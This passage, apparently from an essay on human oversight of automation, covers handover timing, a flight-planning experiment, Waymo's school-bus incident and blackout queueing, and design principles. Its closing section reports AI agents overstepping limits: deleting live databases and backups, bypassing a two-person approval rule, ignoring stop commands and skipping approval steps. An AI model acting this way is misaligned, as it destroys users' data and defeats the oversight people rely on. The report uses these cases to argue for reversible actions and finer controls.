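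*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and compared simulator results with figures from real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars may have been watching the road or have had special training, so this average does not show that ordinary drivers are faster than the simulators suggest.

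After first touching the wheel in a takeover, the driver still has to understand the situation and steer round the obstacle. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds in total, but one study in the review found that drivers had low situation awareness with that limit. Recommended times in the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Where they could calculate the time left under the recommendation after the driver's first input, it averaged six seconds.

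If a car asks for help too early, the driver may also see nothing wrong and take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a time limit that varies with the driver and the situation, but the car would then have to predict how long a particular person will need. It would also have to detect the problem early enough to give the driver that time, which an unexpected disturbance may prevent.

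Evidence on drivers who are supposed to keep watching the road is less settled. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, while others did not.

Remote operators face some of the same difficulties, and they also cannot feel the car move. Tesla limits the problem by letting its operators take over only when a car is stationary or barely moving. Staff at companies that use only remote assistance never have to take control of the car, but they still have to understand a scene they have just joined.

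### A poor route between two storms

A person with enough time may still go wrong if the machine's suggestion affects how they think about the problem. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to reroute four simulated flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning program.

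The ten pilots in the sketching group drew their own routes on a map, and the program calculated fuel and arrival times. Ten others could also ask the program for the shortest route within limits they chose, such as no more than light turbulence. For the last ten, the program suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. These pilots could still draw their own routes or ask for different ones.

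The program was brittle because it treated weather forecasts as certain. In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The forecast showed a gap, but summer storms in Texas are volatile and the two might have merged, so a western route was safer.

One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the group that could ask for a suggestion and four in the group that received one automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as one design leading four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the groups were small. If the design made no difference and five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route anyway, there would still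 be about a 15 percent chance that no more than one of them would be in the sketching group.

The pilots' behaviour is more informative than the totals. Those who received an automatic suggestion did not accept it blindly, and nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction. One drew a western route but rejected it after noticing moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. He then took the eastern route without examining the storms beside it as closely. Afterwards he said he would have preferred to go west.

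Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Several pilots had rejected an alternative because of one flaw, which left the program's suggestion as the only option. Telling them not to trust the program too much might not have helped, because they believed they had checked its plan.

Pilots also chose poor routes when the program made no suggestions. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern route. Of the 20 pilots with more help, 19 went north. In the Texas case, one sketching pilot went round the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. The pilot in that group who chose the poor route between the storms did so without any suggestion from the program.

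In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) evaluated the designs with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. They found that a suggestion given while people were still forming their own view could affect how they assessed the situation and judged other solutions. So if the machine's answer comes first, the person who makes the final decision is not an independent check on the machine.

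A program can also check the user's answer instead of proposing its own. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues studied programs of this kind for identifying antibodies in blood, and their system did not induce the kind of error that the flight planner had. People had to examine the evidence before they saw the computer's feedback, so they were less likely to start from its mistake.

This comparison is between two quite different jobs, so the order of the advice may not explain all of the difference. A critic detects only the mistakes it has the knowledge to recognise, so one that treated forecasts as certain would not have objected to the route between the storms. The person also has to solve the whole problem first, so automation saves less time than it was meant to.

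### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was behaving correctly until a remote agent's answer led it to commit a traffic violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, describes the incident.

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

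The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and there was no crash.

The preliminary report gives no reason for the agent's answer. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but that does not establish what the agent could see on the screen. The agent had just joined the scene, without the understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operators built up before a shift. Four cars had already driven past the bus, which might have made its signals look inactive. The effect found in the flight-planning experiment is a less likely explanation, because the car's question did not suggest an answer.

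The incident matters for premise 5 because the agent received the question, had the authority to answer and did so, yet the result was worse than if nobody had replied and the car had stayed stopped. Suppose Waymo's cars ask this question 1,000 times, the signals are active in 900 cases, and the agents answer correctly 99 percent of the time. Nine cars would then pass buses with active signals because of the agents' mistakes. If the cars waited instead, none would pass a bus with active signals, but they would hold up traffic behind the other 100 buses.

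A single incident cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. Austin's school district has reported several other violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including one two days after this incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. The preliminary report describes an agent's answer only in the 12 January case, so the other violations may have had different causes. It also doesn't include how often agents correctly kept a car waiting.

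### Late handovers in the cockpit

Pilots are in the aircraft and have far more training than a newly hired remote agent, but automation can still leave them with a problem they don't understand. Rayo and colleagues traced what the automated systems did at each stage of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, and how the crews responded. Besides the problems with alarms, the findings Woods lists include several ways automation made recovery harder.

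One automated system can hide a fault in another by correcting for it so well that the crew see nothing wrong, while the aircraft moves towards an unusual state that is harder to recover from. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is out of control.

A delivery robot's steering software could mask a slow puncture. Suppose the soft tyre pulls the robot a little further to the left every minute, and the software compensates by steering a little further to the right. The robot drives straight for 20 minutes, so its supervisor has no reason to look. Then the steering reaches its limit, the robot swerves towards the kerb, and she receives her first alert with only a second or two to respond.

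Crews could also lose track of which system controlled what, because the automation changed its settings without clearly showing the change. Some systems restricted or overruled the crew's attempts to correct problems. Difficulty changing the settings led to what Woods's summary calls "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". Automation sometimes went wrong during the busiest stages of a flight, when the crew had less time than they expected to work out the cause.

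These cases show how a handover can go wrong in practice, which a reaction-time experiment in a simulator cannot. But because the eighteen cases were selected, they cannot be used to estimate how often handovers fail. A crew's slow response also does not by itself show that they were out of the loop, since even a pilot who had been flying by hand might struggle with false readings and systems that worked against each other.

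### The rescues that accident files leave out

The best counterargument is that trained crews often rescue failing automation. Accident investigators rarely see those flights because they don't crash. Suppose automation goes seriously wrong on 1,000 flights and the crews recover 990 of them. The accident files would contain only the ten flights that crews failed to recover. Someone who read only those files could conclude that pilots are useless in an emergency, even though they had succeeded 99 percent of the time.

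Rayo and colleagues' sample partly avoids this bias because it includes incidents as well as accidents. One theme they drew from it is that crews are central to resolving automation's misbehaviour, often by changing which systems are on and what each controls. Woods also recommends studying how engineers who run large computer services handle the many incidents that could have become outages but did not.

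The reply shows that premise 5 can hold, but mostly for people whose employers have prepared them. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, work with a colleague and are in the aircraft from the start of the flight. A remote agent may have none of these advantages. A high rescue rate also does not show that automation did no harm, because the same crews might have recovered more flights if they had noticed the trouble earlier.

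This kind of preparation is expensive, and it does not get cheaper as the machine improves. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the greatest investment in training. A company whose robots need a person once a day gets much of that training free through ordinary work. If they need one only once a year, the company has to pay for practice on problems its staff may never meet. Those staff are also the ones a manager looking for savings is most likely to cut.

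## When many machines need help at once

Premise 5 requires that a person learn of the trouble in time. This is easy when one robot gets stuck and its supervisor is free, but in a blackout or a flood, hundreds of machines may request help within minutes of each other. A company that has cut its supervisors until the rest are busy all day has nobody free to handle those extra requests.

### How many machines one person can serve

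Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person spends on each intervention. Then:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

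Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes unaided and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes, its supervisor can give nine other robots a minute each, so she can serve ten in all.

She would reach ten only if the requests never overlapped and she could switch between robots instantly. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, partly because people can keep only a limited amount of information about each one in mind.

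Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as on the robot. In one of their examples, a simple robot drives straight until it reaches a tree or a rock, so it stops sooner where obstacles are denser. A disturbance can therefore reduce fan-out within minutes without any change to the robot's software. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a more accurate model than those based on neglect time, but the simple formula is enough to show what happens when many machines need help at once.

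### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The ratio may have changed since, because the fleet has grown to more than 4,000. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes the assistants as a general pool. An assistant handles a request from one car, then takes a request from another. The company plans its staffing from records of how often cars request help, by city and time of day.

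Waymo keeps those rates secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose each car runs for 30 minutes unaided and then needs half a minute of help. One assistant can serve 61 cars (30/0.5 + 1), so 70 assistants can serve 4,270. With 3,000 cars on the road, about 49 assistants are busy on average and 21 are free. If the cars need help independently of each other, more than 70 will need it at once only about 0.2 percent of the time.

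Now suppose a blackout affects 1,000 of the cars, and each of these runs for only two minutes before it needs half a minute of help. Fan-out falls to 2/0.5 + 1, or 5, so the 70 assistants can serve only 350 such cars. Even if they ignore the rest of the fleet, a long queue forms:

1. Each assistant answers two requests a minute, so all 70 together answer 140.
2. Shared among 1,000 cars, that gives each car an answer every 1,000/140 minutes, or about 7.1 minutes.
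3. The car drives for 2 of those minutes and receives help for 0.5. It spends the remaining 4.6 minutes waiting.

If each car stands still until it gets an answer, about 720 of the 1,000 are stationary at any moment, compared with 200 if there were enough assistants to avoid a queue. There is also little time to react, because the number of stationary cars passes 650 within five minutes if the requests come at random times.

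In practice the assistants could not ignore the other 2,000 cars. The table shows the average wait if all 3,000 share the pool and the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive.

| Cars in the blackout | Average wait for every car in the fleet |
|---|---|
| 100 | a few seconds |
| 200 | 1.3 minutes |
| 500 | 4.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.7 minutes |

The pool runs out of free assistants when the blackout affects about 113 cars, less than 4 percent of the fleet. Beyond that, a car in Phoenix waits as long as a car in San Francisco, even though the lights in Phoenix are working. A shared pool is efficient when cars get into trouble independently, because a busy hour in one city usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere, but it also spreads the delay to other cities when one city needs every assistant.

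A six-hour blackout of this kind once a year would raise the company's average request rate by well under 1 percent, so the yearly average would give almost no warning of the surge in requests. Staffing based on averages works if failures are independent, but a shared disturbance causes many failures at once.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

In one real case, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city on a Saturday. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak. Traffic lights went dark across the area.

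Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

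In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply. The table combines the company's times with those in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on the records of the city's emergency services.

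| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power fails. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation surge. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ring Waymo's hotline and ask the company to move the car. |
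| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher rings about another Waymo, which is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. City staff ring again to ask when someone will come for the car in the ambulance's way. |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some cars stopped more than once. Accounts of the day, including SFCTA's and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), often give this number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

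People had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA counts at least 63 such cases. KQED reports that the company counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, plus two cars moved by emergency workers. City records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents. The company has not published how long the stops lasted, which matters more than their number because a three-minute stop is a nuisance while a 40-minute stop can hold up an ambulance.

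SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. The agency considers these figures an undercount because its staff were too busy to write everything down.

Both the cars' requests for help and the city's calls to Waymo met long delays. While the cars waited for assistants, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. The calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted the company directly.

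An emergency six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, had been a warning. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### Safe for one car but not for a fleet

A single car that is unsure about a dark intersection can sensibly wait a few seconds while somebody checks, because other drivers can go round it and an assistant is probably free. When hundreds of cars follow the same rule at once, other drivers can't get round them and an assistant is unlikely to be free. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software; each car did roughly what its designers intended.

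The harm grows with the number of stalled cars. Suppose an ambulance must pass through 20 intersections. Its chance of meeting at least one stalled car is 2 percent if one intersection in 1,000 is blocked, and 64 percent if one in 20 is. Each car also stays stalled longer, because the surge that stopped it has lengthened the queue for help.

Human drivers also get confused at dark traffic signals, and they caused much of that evening's gridlock, but they don't all wait for permission from the same 70 people. Cars that run the same software tend to hesitate in the same places for the same reason, so their failures are less independent than those of the drivers they replace.

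In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether stopping in a traffic lane is a safe stop. He says a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one companies claim for driverless taxis. By that standard, the rule was already doubtful for a single car, and the blackout made the problem visible.

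Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand in a line and only the front one has a clear road, an assistant who answers the fifth car's request first wastes half a minute, because that car still can't move and may soon send another request. A company can therefore lose more time than it would from the staff shortage alone. To avoid this, it has to decide which car to free first, which is difficult if its systems treat every car as independent.

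The risk also rises as fleets grow. Koopman and Missy Cummings, another autonomous-vehicle researcher, want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### What the company changed

Waymo suspended its service nearly five hours after the outage began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, company representatives said Waymo waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Both are reasonable grounds for waiting a little, but the cars kept adding to the queue while Waymo waited.

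The company has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces how often they request help. In the invented example, avoiding the queue by staffing alone would take about 233 assistants instead of 70. The existing 70 could cope if the affected cars ran for 13 minutes between requests instead of two. Reducing requests would probably cost less than hiring, provided that the cars are right to proceed without help.

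Waymo apologised at a hearing before the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that he could not say how many people it had added. He also could not promise to connect the cars' software to the city's warnings to avoid an area. The company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

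Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines. A Waymo director replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible, since how long a car waits for help depends on how many assistants are free rather than where they sit. Supervisor Myrna Melgar made a better-founded criticism, telling KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

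Since 1 July 2026, California law has required driverless-car companies to staff a line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. In May, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it protects passengers and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and procedures, and in August CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion. The city had asked the commission to require drills, which would provide stronger evidence than Waymo's description.

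The blackout marker, one of the earlier changes, did not help in the Fourth of July gridlock, when road space and electricity ran short. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that some of the stranded cars drove off once the traffic cleared.

In November Waymo acted earlier. It tracked a storm in advance, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet probably meant fewer stuck cars, but nobody can measure the benefit without knowing how many would have got stuck with the full fleet running.

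A shared disturbance can also begin inside the company, where no weather forecast or power company can warn of it. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

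### Saturation and spare capacity

David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility offers a general explanation of such collapses. It applies to any unit that has to adapt to events, such as a person, team, machine or company. Each unit has a limited range of responses, and it reaches saturation when it has used them all while demands are still growing. Waymo's assistants reached saturation when all of them were busy and requests kept coming.

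Near that point, the important quantity is the spare capacity a unit still has for the next demand, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. In the invented example, this includes the 21 assistants who are free on an ordinary day and anything else the company can still do, such as recalling cars or calling in more staff. A unit can stretch gracefully if it notices that its spare capacity is shrinking and adds more before it runs out. Waymo's new alert serves this purpose. A manager who waits until every assistant is busy before calling in more staff is too late, because a queue will form before they arrive.

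According to the theory, no unit can always do this alone, so each unit also depends on its neighbours. In December, the neighbours included police officers who directed traffic and firefighters who moved cars. Neighbours can also reduce each other's capacity. Dispatchers had less time for other emergencies while they were on hold with Waymo, and in the shared pool, requests from San Francisco would lengthen the wait in Phoenix.

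Woods argues that brittle systems fail less often than they otherwise would because some people improvise to fill the gaps. The firefighters did this for robotaxis, though nobody had hired them to, and the head of the city's emergency department complained that they had become "default roadside assistance". Their help also hid part of the problem, since a car that a firefighter pushes aside does not appear in the company's records as a long delay.

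Some of the theory is too general to test. No observation could refute the claim that every unit has limits, because if a company survives a blackout, a supporter can say the blackout was within the company's limits. Claims about spare capacity have the same problem unless someone specifies in advance what counts as spare capacity. After the Fourth of July, anyone could say Waymo had too few tow trucks, but the theory did not identify tow trucks beforehand.

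Other parts make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- People overestimate how much their system can take. A company could ask its managers how many cars a blackout would have to affect before waits exceeded a minute, then send simulated requests to the assistants and see. In the invented example, a manager who multiplied 70 assistants by a fan-out of 5 would answer 350, but the other cars also need help, and waits pass a minute at fewer than 200.
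- Spare capacity protects against surges. If two centres handle the same average load, the one with more free staff should have shorter waits in a sudden surge. If it doesn't, something other than staffing limits the response, such as blocked roads.
- Neighbours help less if the same disturbance affects them. On the day of the blackout, the fire department received 58 percent more calls than usual, so each car it moved cost more than on a quiet day. Researchers could compare how quickly outside help arrives in a local breakdown and in a citywide emergency.

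One blackout isn't enough to answer any of these questions, because nobody can rerun it with more assistants or a less busy fire department. Comparing many smaller surges in help requests would be more informative, and Waymo's confidential records of those requests could make that possible.

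## Designing systems so that people can step in

Even a company with plenty of available assistants needs machines that call them at the right moment and controls that let them change what happens next. Past failures suggest eight design principles.

| Failure | Principle |
|---|---|
| A robot stuck on a thin branch detects no problem | State the operating envelope and check it while the machine runs |
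| Steering hides a soft tyre until the last second | Ask early and with context |
| Pilots lose track of which system controls what | Make the machine's state and next step visible, and let people redirect it |
| Pilots accept a program's route between two storms | Criticise human plans rather than replace them |
| A robot tips a meal into the gutter | Keep actions reversible |
| Operators forget how to run the plant by hand | Keep people practised |
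| A blackout leaves cars queueing for assistants | Hold spare human capacity |
| A car drives past a school bus on an agent's wrong answer | Test the machine and the person together under disturbance |

Researchers have tested a few of these in experiments. Others rest mainly on accident reports and common sense.

### When help is worth its cost

Suppose a robot succeeds at a manoeuvre with probability *p* alone and *q* with help. A failure costs *L*, and help costs *c*, which includes the person's time and any delay. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L* without help and (1 − *q*)*L* + *c* with it, so the robot should ask when:

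(*q* − *p*) · *L* > *c*

A semi-autonomous system should ask for help when the increase in its probability of success, multiplied by the loss from failure, exceeds the cost of help. For example, suppose a delivery robot gets down a high kerb 95 percent of the time alone and 99 percent of the time with help, and help costs $5. The robot should ask for help if a failure would cost more than $125.

| | Failure costs $500 | Failure costs $50 |
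|---|---|---|
| Expected cost alone | $25.00 | $2.50 |
| Expected cost with help | $10.00 | $5.50 |
| Effect of asking | saves $15.00 | wastes $3.00 |

The break-even loss is $125, so a robot at the same kerb should ask a person for help when it is carrying a camera but not when it is carrying dinner.

The rule fails when the robot is overconfident, because it depends on the robot's own estimate of *p*. With $500 at stake, the robot asks only if that estimate is below 98 percent. A robot that estimates 98.5 percent never asks, which costs the company $15 each time. If the kerb is icy and the true chance of success is 60 percent, the same estimate costs $190 each time.

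An estimate of the chance of success that is right on average helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 kerbs are easy and 100 are hard. The system has a 99 percent chance of succeeding alone on an easy kerb and a 59 percent chance on a hard one. The average is still 95 percent, and a person's help raises success on the hard kerbs to 99 percent.

| Policy, with $500 at stake | Expected cost per 1,000 kerbs |
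|---|---|
| Never ask | $25,000 |
| Always ask | $10,000 |
| Ask only at the hard kerbs | $5,500 |

A robot that has only an accurate estimate of its average success rate will always ask for help. To save the other $4,500, it has to tell hard kerbs from easy ones. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were bad at telling hard tasks from easy ones, even after a correction for overconfidence.

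The helper's reliability also matters. If a tired supervisor raises success only to 96 percent, the gain is worth $5 and asking has no net benefit. Conformal prediction does not account for these costs, so a designer who uses it has to choose a stricter error rate where mistakes are expensive.

### Learning which actions need approval

The rule treats each request separately, but a robot on a long trip makes many such choices, and one can affect the next. A competence-aware system plans these choices together. For each step, it chooses an action and how closely a person should supervise it.

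*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines such a system as a combination of three models, which cover the task, the permitted levels of autonomy and how people respond. The system treats "cross the road with approval" and "cross the road unsupervised" as different actions with different costs. Its planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost within the limits of an autonomy profile, κ, where κ(*s*, *a*) gives the levels of autonomy allowed for action *a* in situation *s*.

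The system adjusts its level of autonomy as people approve or override its choices. Suppose supervisors approve 98 of a robot's 100 crossings on quiet streets and 60 of 100 on busy ones. If the robot's model doesn't include traffic, it records 79 percent approval overall and keeps asking for approval on every street. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes a method that uses people's feedback to find such missing features. With traffic in the model, the robot can cross quiet streets alone and ask only at busy ones.

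Basich and colleagues first tested the method on robot delivery and driving, and *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) aims to apply it in the open world, outside the laboratory. The method depends on careful answers from people. If a bored supervisor approves everything, the recorded approval rate approaches 100 percent, and the planner drops the approval step even at the crossings where the robot most needs it.

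### Checking limits while the machine runs

A written operating envelope is useful only if someone or something compares it with current conditions. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes rescue drones whose permissions people can change during a flight. A drone might normally be allowed to start tracking a possible drowning victim without waiting for confirmation. If the weather changes to conditions its vision software was not trained on, the operator can withdraw that permission.

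Software can make the same comparison for anything it measures, such as wind or light. It can also report how close the machine is to its limits. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) argues that automation should signal when it is having trouble or nearing the limit of its authority, even if it has not yet failed. If a delivery robot's steering takes 20 minutes to reach its limit as a tyre goes soft, a warning at half the limit gives the supervisor ten minutes to step in instead of a second or two.

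Systems usually alert a person when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues warn that machines tend to cross such thresholds too early or too late. A robot on a sloping pavement might steer at half its limit all day with nothing wrong. A better signal might be how much more it steers than other robots on the same street. Experiments on failure detectors support run-time checks for familiar kinds of problems, but give little reason to rely on them for new kinds.

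### Questions that a person can answer

How early a machine should ask for help depends on how long a person needs to understand the scene. Zilberstein cites driving research that found that people who do not scan across a curve about five to eight seconds before approaching it fail to slow down enough. A car that hands over control two seconds before the curve therefore gives even an alert driver too little time. He suggests that a system can also gain time through idle actions, such as waiting somewhere safe until the person is ready.

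A robot that asks for help as early as possible would waste people's time. Zilberstein uses the term "bother cost" for how often, or for how long, a machine asks for help. If 95 of 100 blocked paths clear within 30 seconds, a robot that calls at once interrupts somebody unnecessarily 95 times and saves only 30 seconds on each of the other five. It should call early only if waiting could do harm.

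The request also has to give the supervisor enough information to act on. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes that machines assess several aspects of their competence, including how well they know the world and themselves, and how well they can carry out the task. A supervisor can do more with "position uncertain, motors normal" than with a single confidence score of 70 percent. For the school bus in Austin, a useful request might have included the last ten seconds of video and a warning that the car would drive on if the agent answered "No".

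Such a request should probably leave out the machine's answer at first, so that it does not sway the agent as the flight planner's suggestions swayed some pilots. Like the blood-testing programs, a car could check the agent's answer afterwards, comparing it with its own estimate and asking for a second look if the two disagree. This would catch only some mistakes, because the car asks for help when its estimate is uncertain. Someone would also need to test the method on remote assistance.

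### Machines that people can read and redirect

Klein and colleagues treat work with automation as a joint activity, like a conversation or a relay race, and ask what each party must do for the others. Machines, for example, must make their status and intentions obvious, a property engineers call observability. Cockpit automation often failed to do this, leaving pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next.

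Putting the information on a screen may not be enough. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander could not tell whether one of his officers had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. A similar problem arises when a supervisor is watching twenty camera pictures, because a robot cannot detect whether she has seen its warning light. It could request an acknowledgement and call a colleague if she doesn't respond.

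Systems also need directability, which means that people can change what the machine does as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are limits on behaviour that people can alter while the machine is running, without rewriting its code. For example, a supervisor could bar a robot from driving on the road until the street sweeper has gone. Policies give her an option between leaving the robot to act on its own and steering it herself.

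*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, bases a method called coactive design on interdependence, the ways each party's work depends on the other's. Designers go through a task step by step and ask who must contribute and who could usefully do so. For example, a robot facing a fallen branch must get permission to use the gutter. It can discover on its own that the branch won't move, but a supervisor can save it a thirty-second wait by telling it. A designer who asks only what the robot can do alone would leave out the button for sending that message.

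The evidence for these ideas consists mostly of case studies. The DARPA Robotics Challenge team whose operators could switch between levels of control came from Johnson's institute. Its second place is encouraging, but nobody ran the same robot with a worse interface for comparison. Agrawal and colleagues designed drones that display a reason for every decision, and showed that they could use the design to describe both a river search and a building fire. They did not measure whether it led to more rescues.

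Klein and colleagues also point out that the more a machine adapts, the harder it is for people to predict, a difficulty that has grown since 2004. A simple robot that always waits thirty seconds is easy to supervise, while one that improvises a new manoeuvre each time may do better alone but be harder to correct.

### Between full delegation and the off switch

Software agents improvise a lot, and many give their users few ways to redirect them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, sorting the failures into 12 kinds and recording how independently each agent was working. In 453 incidents a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and in 242 the agent took the lead. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups.

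Four of the incidents involved deleted data or systems.

| Agent | What it did | Why people could not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes | The freeze was an instruction, and nothing enforced it |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated an environment while fixing a bug, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours | It had inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes |
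| A Cursor agent at PocketOS, 2026 | Deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds | An access token meant for managing web domains also allowed deletion |
| An OpenClaw agent, 2026 | Deleted more than 200 emails from its user's inbox | It ignored stop commands from her phone, so she had to run to her computer |

Wang and colleagues found that users could hand over authority or withdraw it completely but had almost no controls in between. Figma had to switch off an entire design feature when it kept reproducing Apple's weather app. A prohibition typed into a prompt is weak because the agent receives it in the same form as every other instruction and weighs it against the rest.

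Useful intermediate controls would limit what the agent can do. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only had permission to report, it would have given him a list. The Replit agent could likewise have worked on a copy of the database, with no password for the real one.

Approval steps are another such control, and Wang and colleagues describe several ways they fail. The agent may skip the step, or the step may be missing for the one operation that matters. The agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, as Kiro did. The person may also start approving requests out of habit.

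The PocketOS case shows why reversibility matters. Nobody can intervene in nine seconds. If the deletion command had moved the data to a store that the agent could not reach, and kept it there for 30 days, the company would have had that long to recover it. Wang and colleagues stress that designers have to arrange this beforehand, because undoing an action requires something that the action left intact. Some actions leave nothing to restore. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not give the place back.

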